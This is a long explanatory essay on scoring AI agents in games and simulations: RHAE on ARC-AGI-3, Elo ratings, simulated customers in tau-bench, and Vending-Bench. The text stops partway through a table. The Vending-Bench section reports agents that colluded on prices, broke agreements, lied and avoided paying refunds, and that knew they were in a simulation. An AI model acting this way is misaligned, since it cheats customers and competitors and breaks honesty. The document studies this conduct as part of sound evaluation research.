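In Tetris, the score is the number of pieces dropped plus the number of lines cleared. On a standard board, a line has ten squares and a piece has four, so an agent can clear at most four lines for every ten pieces. Lines therefore make up less than 30% of the total, and the score mostly measures how long the agent survives. Survival is a reasonable thing to measure in Tetris, since an agent survives by clearing lines, but this isn't obvious from the name "Tetris score".

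Points in adventure games are less reliable. Phan and colleagues found that designers often used them to reward exploration or encourage replay, so points track progress through the main story poorly. *The Witness*, one of the Infocom games, has as many as 30 endings.

### When partial credit misleads

Scoring by milestones or points relies on the assumption that an agent with more of them is closer to finishing. This assumption can fail in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *PACE* (2026) explains that the player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner can never come out.

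Suppose that a level has one box, and that there is one empty square between its target and the left wall. The box starts one row below the target and three columns to the right, so it is four squares away, counting sideways and up. The agent pushes it left three times, which puts it directly below the target, where one push up would solve the puzzle. But the agent pushes it left once more, against the wall. The puzzle is now unsolvable, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push the box back. The box ends two squares from its target, so a score based on the final distance gives the agent 50%. A score based on the best distance gives it 75%, because the box was one square away before the last push. An agent that had never touched the box would get 0%, although it could still solve the puzzle.

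Evaluators have tried several ways to solve this problem. The modular-harness paper counts the boxes on targets until the first *deadlock*, the point at which the level can no longer be solved. The agent keeps credit for boxes placed before then, even if one of them caused the deadlock by blocking the way. *MageBench* (2024) first used a reward that subtracts a penalty for every step. The final reward depended largely on how long the run lasted, so the researchers switched to the highest reward reached at any point in the run. This removes the effect of run length, but an agent loses nothing by ruining the puzzle afterwards.

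Scoring an agent on the best point it reached is fair only if the agent can return to that point. *TextQuests* saves the game at every step and lets the agent restore any earlier position, so it can return to its best one. In Sokoban without an undo button, the agent has no way back. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) warns more generally that partial credit may reward milestones that were temporary or that the agent later reversed.

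A better measure of progress is the number of actions the agent still needs. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses this measure in mazes with keys, doors and gates. An agent beside the goal but behind a locked door may still need many actions, because it has to go back for the key. A program searches through combinations of position, inventory and open doors to find the shortest way to finish. Picking up the right key shortens the remaining route, so the agent gets credit for it without anyone listing the key as a milestone. In the Sokoban example, no route would remain after the last push, so the agent would get no credit.

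This method requires an environment small enough to search. Even Sokoban is hard to search, because, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general solution is known for such problems. For a simulated business or a long adventure game, evaluators will usually have to rely on milestones and accept some error.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

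These progress measures take little account of wasted actions. An agent that finds a door at once and one that first tries every wall can reach the same milestones. *FlashAdventure* reports the number of steps separately, while *ARC-AGI-3*, the set of games without instructions, includes efficiency in the score through a measure called *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The idea comes from robot navigation, where a similar measure gives a robot more credit for taking a shorter path to its destination.

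The calculation starts with a single level. If the human baseline is h actions and the agent finishes in a actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An unfinished level scores 0. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, defines the baseline in its current rules (*ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*) as the median first-time player among those who finished the level. If the number of players is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two.

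The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k,

E = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + … + n)].

The first term in the brackets is a ceiling equal to the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The total score is the average of E over all games.

For example, a game might have five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the next two, and fails the last.

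| Level and weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.75 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 4.75/15 = 31.7%. Without squaring, it would be 6.5/15 = 43.3%. The ceiling of 10/15 = 66.7% has no effect here, because it matters only when an agent beats the human baseline on the levels it finishes and could otherwise make up for the levels it doesn't finish.

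The cutoff at five times the human count also affects the result. In this example, it would stop the agent's run after 250 actions on level 5. The cutoff takes little from the score for the level where it applies, since an agent that finishes a level with its last permitted action gets only (1/5)² = 4% for it. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore describes the loss as negligible. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so the cutoff also takes away whatever it would have scored on later levels. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions for level 1, where people need 10, and then matches people on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the cutoff but 0 with it, because it would never leave level 1. Such an agent may be rare, but a player has to work out the controls on level 1, which can take extra actions.

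### What squaring and weighting reward

The developers square the ratio to separate agents that understand a game from agents that try everything. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% of the credit, instead of the 50% it would get without squaring, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%.

As a result, the score changes a lot with efficiency near the human level and very little far below it. An agent that improves from five times the human count to three times gains 7 points on a level, while one that improves from twice the human count to matching it gains 75. When the benchmark came out, every model was in the range where the score changes little, so the scores gave little information about which levels the models had finished.

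Squaring can also put an agent that finishes a game behind one that doesn't. An agent that completes all five levels in the example at twice the human count scores 25%. The agent in the table scores 31.7% without finishing, and an agent that plays three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. Without squaring, the agent that finished would score 50% and come first. It is debatable which of the three is the most capable, but anyone who reads the score as a completion rate will wrongly conclude that the agent that finished completed the least.

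The weights favour later levels because the first is a tutorial that an agent can sometimes pass by luck. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the score and the first only a fifteenth. An agent that takes five times as many steps as the human count loses 6.4 points on level 1 but 32 on level 5, so it scores better by experimenting early and applying the lessons later, which seems a sensible thing to reward. The games in the public set have six to ten levels, so the last level is usually worth somewhat less than a third.

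The developers also compare each level separately, because adding up all the actions in a game would hide differences on short levels. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five, so a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would add about as many actions as the whole of level 1.

momom2, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that RHAE punishes any play below the human level and leaves no room to measure play above it, so that it is close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches people. This goes too far for agents that are nearly as efficient as people, since taking 10% more actions still earns 83%. For agents that are several times slower, the objection is mostly right. Publishing the number of levels completed next to the RHAE score would solve much of the problem.

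### The rules changed after launch

Two sets of launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 have been published. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten human players and that a level score could not exceed 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline became the median player and the cap rose to 1.15. The version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper dated 20 April gives new scores for the same four models.

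| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by the second-best player partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

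Both changes can only raise a score or leave it the same, since the median player never takes fewer actions than the second-best, so they can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. The changelog lists new versions of 15 games on the same day, but those games are public, and the launch scores come from a set that is not. Perhaps the evaluators ran the models again. In any case, the order of four models that all scored 0.5% or less means very little, and newer models have long since overtaken them.

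The new cap is also ambiguous. The formula in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level score can reach 1.32, but the maximum is 1.15 in both the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation. An agent that finishes four levels in far fewer steps than people, but takes twice the human count on the fifth, would score 96.5% by the formula, 85% by the text and 75% under the March rules. The difference had no effect on the models' scores at launch, but it could matter a great deal for agents that play about as well as people.

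### Scoring harm separately

An efficient agent may still do things it shouldn't, so Phan and colleagues give each run in TextQuests a harm score as well as a progress score. Earlier researchers had labelled harmful actions in the games by how harmful they were. The harm score for a game is the sum of these ratings over all the harmful actions the agent takes, and the evaluators average it across the 25 games. They also run every model once with the official hint booklets and once without.

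| Model (2025) | Progress, no hints | Progress, hints | Harm, no hints | Harm, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 21.2 | 13.8 |

Differences in progress can't fully explain differences in harm scores, although an agent that gets further in a game will meet more opportunities to do harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4's harm score was more than 60% higher. GPT-OSS 120B made less than a third of GPT-5's progress but had a higher harm score. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress, and its harm score fell slightly.

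Because the harm score is a sum, it tends to grow with the length of a run. An agent that scores 10 after 100 steps has done more harm per step (0.10) than one that scores 20 after 500 steps (0.04). Phan and colleagues recommend dividing the score by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

### One number or several?

Xuan and colleagues argue that evaluators should report outcome, process and risk separately. They accept a single number for ranking systems, but not as the only result. They consider the objection that task success is the only robust measure, because any process score depends on somebody's opinion of what a good process is. They reply that a success rate also depends on an opinion, that all successful runs are equally good. To make process scores less subjective, they would base them on things an evaluator can check, such as the number of actions, failed tool calls,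 broken rules and recoveries from errors. This helps, but the customer-service runs show that a violation can be easy to check and still hardly matter.

A single score is useful partly because a competition needs a winner and people find it hard to compare long rows of figures. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives a more principled reason. An agent can use up time, data and computing power, and it can take risks. The paper deliberately reduces all of these to the number of actions, which can be counted in the same way for people and machines. It adds that an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards. This is plausible in a puzzle game where any move might lose a life, but it is a poor guide in settings where one action can do most of the damage, as when the agent in the simulated company changed the name of a chat account to that of the colleague it was supposed to ask.

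A evaluation can also keep a single score but let serious violations disqualify a run. When Cao and colleagues did this with their customer-service results, the ranking of the models changed, and the share of tasks that a model completed properly in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%. This method suits rules that an agent must never break, such as checking a customer's authorisation before a payment. It is too harsh for small lapses, and someone must still decide which violations are serious.

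Adding the measures together requires weighting them, and the weights can decide the ranking. Suppose an evaluator takes the TextQuests scores without hints and subtracts some multiple of harm from progress. Grok 4 stays ahead of o3 only if each point of harm subtracts less than about 0.03 points of progress. GPT-5 beats the other four models in the table at any weight, because it made the most progress and did the least harm. Readers can apply their own weights only if the evaluators publish both measures, because a combined score can't be separated back into them.

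## What changes when an opponent, a simulated user or a simulated world answers back?

An agent's score in a maze or a text adventure reflects its performance in a fixed environment. If the environment contains a *counterpart*, meaning an opponent, partner or customer that responds to the agent, the score also depends on how the counterpart behaves. An agent that wins 70% of its chess games may play well or may have faced weak opponents, and one that satisfies 70% of its customers may have had patient ones. Evaluators can estimate the counterpart's effect or try to hold it constant, but neither method works perfectly.

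### Ratings from matches

Rating systems estimate the strength of all players together, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each player i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with strength 3 should therefore win three quarters of its games against a player with strength 1. Evaluators look for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely, usually counting a draw as half a win. They then convert the strengths to the *Elo scale*, which comes from chess, with R = 400 log₁₀ γ. If player i is d points ahead of player j on this scale, the formula becomes

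P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a 200-point lead, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the stronger player should win 1/1.316 = 76% of the games. A 400-point lead gives 91%.

A running Elo rating usually relies on the same curve but changes after every game, which suits people because their skill changes over the years. A released model stays the same, so its first game is as informative as its latest, and evaluators often prefer to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the games at once.

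A rating is hard to interpret without knowing the pool of players behind it. The rating formula uses only differences, so evaluators have to choose a zero, for example by giving the weakest model a rating of 0. A more serious problem is that the formula describes each player by a single strength, although playing style also affects who beats whom. Suppose that agent A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating. Then two near-copies of B join the pool. A now wins 75% of its games against three of its four opponents and 25% against C. That puts A first with 62.5% overall and C last with 37.5%, even though none of the three agents has changed. A similar shift could easily happen on a leaderboard where one company enters several versions of a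 model.

Evaluators can avoid a shifting pool by fixing the opponents, but then they have to decide how strong to make them. *LLMARENA*, an early suite of seven games, includes a party game in which one player secretly has a different word from the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo filled the other four seats, because almost no model would have had a chance against GPT-4. The win rates therefore separate the models only by how well they fooled GPT-3.5 Turbo.

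### Pokémon battles

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems against each other in Pokémon battles. Each player brings a team of creatures, and important facts about that team stay hidden from the opponent until play reveals them. On each turn, both players choose simultaneously from about nine actions. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns, and a rare chance event can change who wins. The organisers ran a contest in the second half of 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

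Karten and colleagues' main rating is a Bradley-Terry fit to an agent's full record, which must include at least 250 battles. An agent that wins half of 250 battles has a margin of error of about six percentage points, or a little over 40 Elo points, so the minimum is too small to rank closely matched agents with confidence. When they compared four rating methods on more than 1.6 million matches, the methods produced the same top three agents but different rankings below them. The top two teams by running Elo rating qualified for the contest's final tournament, along with the next six by full record. Using Elo gave latecomers a chance, since a good streak can raise an Elo rating regardless of earlier results.

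The leading entrants all used reinforcement learning or search rather than a language model's reasoning. Under the newest rules, FoulPlay won the final 50–14. It searches ten or more turns ahead along promising lines and infers hidden facts about the opposing team from clues such as how much damage an attack does. Under the oldest rules, PA-Agent won 50–28 after training first on human battles and then increasingly on battles between AI agents. Systems trained with reinforcement learning also took the first two places in the contest's other track, a race through the opening of a Pokémon adventure game.

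The standard rules put language models at a disadvantage in this comparison, however, because they allow only 60 to 90 seconds per turn. Language-model agents often switched to a simpler method when time ran short, and some lost because they ran out of it. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time. The starting materials probably affected the result too, since 13 of the 16 places in the final tournament went to teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs. But the organisers also supplied a harness for language models, and no team reached the tournament with a purely language-model agent. The result is good evidence that specialists beat the language models of 2025 under short time limits, but weaker evidence about what newer models could do with more time.

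Even the specialist programs were not superhuman. The organisers' strongest had an estimated 71% chance of beating a randomly chosen human player under the newest rules and 82% under the oldest.

### When opponents break the rules

TextArena is an open-source collection of text games in which models play each other online. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports that it opened in January 2025 and that 216 models had played more than 100,000 games by the time the article appeared later that year. TextArena rates the models with *TrueSkill*, which stores an estimate of each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one. Unlike the basic Bradley-Terry formula, TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players.

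*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the end of 2025 in which agents played four games on TextArena. The games were Colonel Blotto (two players secretly divide troops between battlefields), a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia (villagers try to find the killers among them). 76 teams entered 944 agents. In the division with no limit on model size, the team In2AI came first across the first three games with a TrueSkill score of 38.0. Its agent, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B that the team had trained on the games, finished ahead of agents that ran on GPT-5 without such training.

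These ratings depend heavily on how often the opponents made illegal moves. The table shows how many games in the final stage contained at least one error.

| Game | Games with an error | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The program substitutes a default move |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | The game ends |
| Codenames | 38.6% | The game ends |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Depends on the error; the program corrects some |

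In Codenames, every error was an illegal clue, so a team could win many games by giving legal clues, without being especially good at the word game. In Secret Mafia, a small group of error-prone models distorted the results, and the organisers warn that the ranking may reflect how well an agent survived other players' mistakes. They consider the rankings for the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto much easier to interpret. The zero in the first row is partly due to the rules, since an agent that sends nonsense still gets a move.

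To reduce this problem for future entrants, the organisers released a fixed set of highly ranked opponents that seldom caused errors. New agents can play them offline on a set schedule. This makes results comparable over time, although the opponents will gradually become too easy.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, runs Game Arena with Google DeepMind. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three games. The poker tournament included ten models from February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in half of them. Models received the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed to find a legal move in four attempts.

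Poker involves far more luck, so each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The evaluators dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the players' seats for the second run, so that each model held the good cards once. They measured success in big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Model (February 2026) | Chess rating | Big blinds per 100 hands |
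|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.5's Elo ratings at chess imply that Gemini 3 Pro would win more than 99% of games between them, but at poker Gemini 3 Pro lost money and Opus 4.5 made some. In Werewolf, an eight-player game related to Secret Mafia, the two Gemini models again ranked highest. The evaluators estimated a separate contribution for each Werewolf role, because a player's chance of winning depends on the role it draws.

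In poker, a weak opponent can also contribute a lot to a player's overall score. Grok 4 came third, winning an average of 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player by a wide margin. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's high average to large margins in a few pairings. The average would probably be lower without GPT-5 mini in the pool. It is debatable whether this makes Grok 4 a worse player, since good poker players are supposed to win as much as possible from weak opponents. But the individual pairings are a better guide to which of two strong players would win a match.

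By November 2026, the platform had ten games and a combined ranking of 39 models. To produce the ranking, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns every episode into a win, loss or draw between two models and fits one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games. Each game has equal total weight, so games with many episodes don't dominate. The data run to 11 November, except for poker, where they end on 8 October and cover only 28 models.

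| Model | Combined rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| GPT-6 Luna (39th) | 78 | 69–86 |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was not in the pool. Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon gives it an expected score of only 59% against that model, and even against the last model on the list its expected score is 88%. The chess ratings from February were much further apart. The combined ratings are closer partly because they include games with a lot of luck and games in which the models finish in a different order.

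Two models can therefore have the same combined rating and different strengths. Among the first 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In their direct matches, Opus 5 won every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. After 16 more models joined, Opus 5's lead grew from 4 points to 26. The new opponents may not be the only cause, because the evaluators also reran eight of the original models with a new harness. A reader who saw only the later ranking would think Opus 5 was clearly the better player.

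An agent's results depend on whether it moves first as well as on its opponent. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win with perfect play. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The evaluators therefore had each pair play in both orders.

Playing every pair equally often would waste most of the money on matches with an obvious winner. After each batch of games, the scheduling program estimates the certainty about which of two models is stronger, and above 95% it starts to cut the number of games still planned. At 98%, a plan for 100 games shrinks to 78. Models within 40 points of each other played almost their full allowance of games, while those at least 500 points apart played about 16% of it. The ranking took 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200 and cost $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million. Poker accounted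 for almost three quarters of the spending.

Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on a complete chess tournament with 18 models. Using 1,462 of the 6,120 games, the scheduler produced almost the same ranking as the full tournament. They have checked the method on real games only for chess, where luck matters less than in poker.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) criticises Game Arena because all its metrics record outcomes, such as wins, chips and votes. A poker agent can win a hand while being wrong about what its opponent holds, and the chip count won't show the mistake. The objection applies to the rankings more than to the data, since the platform also records the moves, the models' stated reasoning and the number of illegal moves they attempted. Researchers can use these records to study how a model won, but they need a separate measure.

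### Simulated customers

Testing a customer-service agent requires customers, and paying people to take part in thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so most evaluators use a second language model instead. Each task in τ-bench, the airline and shop test from the previous section, consists of an instruction for the customer, a database and company rules. The model that plays the customer receives the instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain conditions. The agent has the rules and tools for reading and changing the database, but it can learn what the customer wants only by talking to them. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected final state and scores the agent 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The later version, τ², also pairs an agent with a simulated customer.

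Both models can behave differently each time, so a single success says little about reliability. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c out of n trials, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With six successes in eight trials, pass^1 is 6/8 = 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70 = 21%. Evaluators then average the result over all tasks.

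Choosing among the actual trials avoids the upward bias of raising 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%. With few trials, the fourth power is too high on average, because a lucky set of trials raises it by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same ordinary success rate. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^1 of 50% and a pass^4 of 50%. One that solves every task half of the time also has a pass^1 of 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%. Programmers often use a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the example with six successes in eight trials, pass@4 is 100%, because any four trials include at least two successes. Pass@k is suitable when someone can test several drafts of a program and keep one that works, but not for customer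 service, where a customer can't choose a better attempt after the agent has wrongly cancelled a flight.

Errors by the simulated customer also lower pass^k. If they cause one conversation in twenty to fail, even a perfect agent gets a pass^4 of only 0.95⁴ = 81%. Pass^k therefore measures the reliability of the agent and the simulated customer together.

### How realistic are they?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

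The conversations suggest that this is because simulated customers behave differently from people. People often write very short messages and reveal what they want piece by piece. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tend to supply names, addresses and order numbers at once, and when the agent makes a mistake they suggest another approach instead of complaining. The agent therefore has fewer occasions to ask for missing information or calm someone down.

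On a 0–100 index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That trial covered only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a better prompt would help.

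The size of the error also depends on the task and the speaker. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so no fixed correction would repair the scores. Among participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

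It is harder to say how often a simulator's mistake causes the agent to fail. The agent did worse with all four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites Naous and colleagues, who interpret a similar drop as a sign of realism, because cooperative simulators had hidden the assistant's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues instead blame the simulators, which had trouble following complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

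For τ-bench, the second explanation seems more convincing, since an agent can hardly complete an order for a customer who forgets what to buy. But both could be true, and success rates alone can't separate them. Someone would have to read the failed conversations and decide whether the agent or the customer went wrong in each one. Without that count, it isn't safe to attribute either a low or a high success rate entirely to the agent.

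Participants' judgements also differed from the final database check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still be right in some of these cases, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the company's rules forbid, or may not notice a wrong entry in the database. In others it may be wrong, because a task may have more than one acceptable solution and the check accepts only the expected one. Earlier audits had also found errors in some τ-bench tasks. A company considering such an agent would need to know both the check's results and its customers' judgements.

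The participants were playing a role, and each task had only three human conversations, so 63.6% is not the success rate for real customers either. As a reasonable compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators could compare many agents using simulated customers, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking stays the same.

### A vending business that runs for a year

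Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, covers a much longer period than a customer-service conversation. The agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding products, negotiating with suppliers by email, setting prices and keeping the machine stocked. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

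The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, reports that the agent starts with $500 in cash, owes a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt soon afterwards. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but only about 69,000 tokens of that history fit in the model's context at a time, so the agent has to keep notes on orders, prices and promises.

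A bank balance, like a game's own points, lets evaluators score an agent without defining milestones. It also has no maximum, so strong models can keep improving their scores. But money from cheating customers raises the balance as much as money from good planning.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several agents sell in the same area and can write to each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports results from August 2026 for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which exchanged emails under pseudonyms. The agents began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs has described Claude agents that lied and avoided paying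 refunds in the competitive version.

These balances depend on the competitors, just as match ratings do. All the agents can become rich if they all keep prices high, but even a well-run business may earn little if one of them starts a price war. The $11,182 is therefore not comparable with a balance from the version where an agent runs the only business. The misconduct was also more pronounced in the competitive version, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

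The same article reports that the models recognised they were in a simulation, which makes the misconduct harder to interpret. People who bluff at poker are not usually dishonest outside the game, and an agent told to maximise profit in a simulation may likewise treat breaking business rules as part of the game. Andon Labs' co-founder replies that people can reliably tell a game from real life, but that it is less clear that models can. Behaviour in Vending-Bench is good evidence that a model can collude and will do so under these instructions. To find out whether it would also collude in a real business, an evaluator would need a test that the model takes to be real, which is difficult to arrange for a year of trading.

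### When a language model simulates the environment

In Vending-Bench and τ-bench, ordinary software keeps the accounts and records. Some researchers have replaced the whole environment with a language model. The agent types a command, and the model writes the output a real computer would have returned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including Linux terminals, web pages and Android phones. The training data included more than 10 million records of real interaction.

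Simulating a terminal can be useful even though real ones are cheap. It lets an agent practise when the real system is private or the actions are irreversible. A simulated environment is also easy to change. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model is instructed to imitate a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that an installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. With a real computer, someone would have to set up this situation for every test.

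A simulated world is hard to keep consistent when a language model generates it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The command may print nothing, but if the agent tries to open the file twenty turns later, it should get an error. An ordinary program would produce the error automatically because the file is gone, but a language model has to infer the deletion from the history and remember it.

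Their own simulator, Trace2Env, is meant to solve this with written records. It first compiles a reference book about the environment from recorded sessions, then keeps a list of what is currently true during a run. Another program checks each proposed change before adding it to the list. The researchers compared Trace2Env with a simulator that relies only on a prompt.

An agent first attempts each task in the real environment, then attempts the same task in the simulated one. The researchers then replay the complete sequence of actions from the simulated run in the real environment, whether or not that run succeeded in the simulation. If the simulator was accurate, actions that solved the task in the simulation should also solve it in the real environment. The researchers divide the success rate of the replays by the success rate of the agent's real attempts. A ratio near 1 means that the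 actions the agent chose in the simulation succeeded in the real environment about as often as those it chose there directly.

They used two text games, ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks, and SciWorld, which consists of science experiments.

| Game and simulator | Real attempts | Simulated attempts | Replay in the real game | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
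| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

With the prompted simulator, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated household tasks, but almost none of these solutions worked in the real game. In one case, the agent tried to place a box of tissues with the command "put", which the real game doesn't accept. The prompted simulator returned a message that the box was in place, and the agent went on to finish the simulated task. Trace2Env's output correctly showed that nothing had happened, so the agent looked up the available commands, found "move" and used that instead.

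The agent solved 93% of the tasks when it played the real game directly, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the 3%. A replay is stricter than real play because the agent can't react to an error message. Many household tasks in ALFWorld end with putting an object somewhere, so if the simulator regularly accepts a wrong command for that step, this error alone could make most of the replays fail. Fixing it might raise the figure a great deal. The prompted simulator's 45% on SciWorld may be a better indication of its general accuracy, although that test covered only 40 tasks.

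In ALFWorld, the success rate was 97% in the prompted simulator, 88% in Trace2Env and 93% in the real environment. An evaluator who compared only these rates might have chosen the prompted simulator, even though its solutions almost never worked in the real environment. Replaying the actions in the real environment reveals this difference, but evaluators may be unable to do this for private or irreversible systems, where a simulation would be most useful.

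## What have game environments shown about current models?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every language model scored below 1% on its games, which have no stated rules or goal. By November the best model scored about 80%. Scores are comparable only if the setup stays the same, so the table below includes only results from ARC Prize's Standard harness. This harness gives every model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The games are from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish.

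| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
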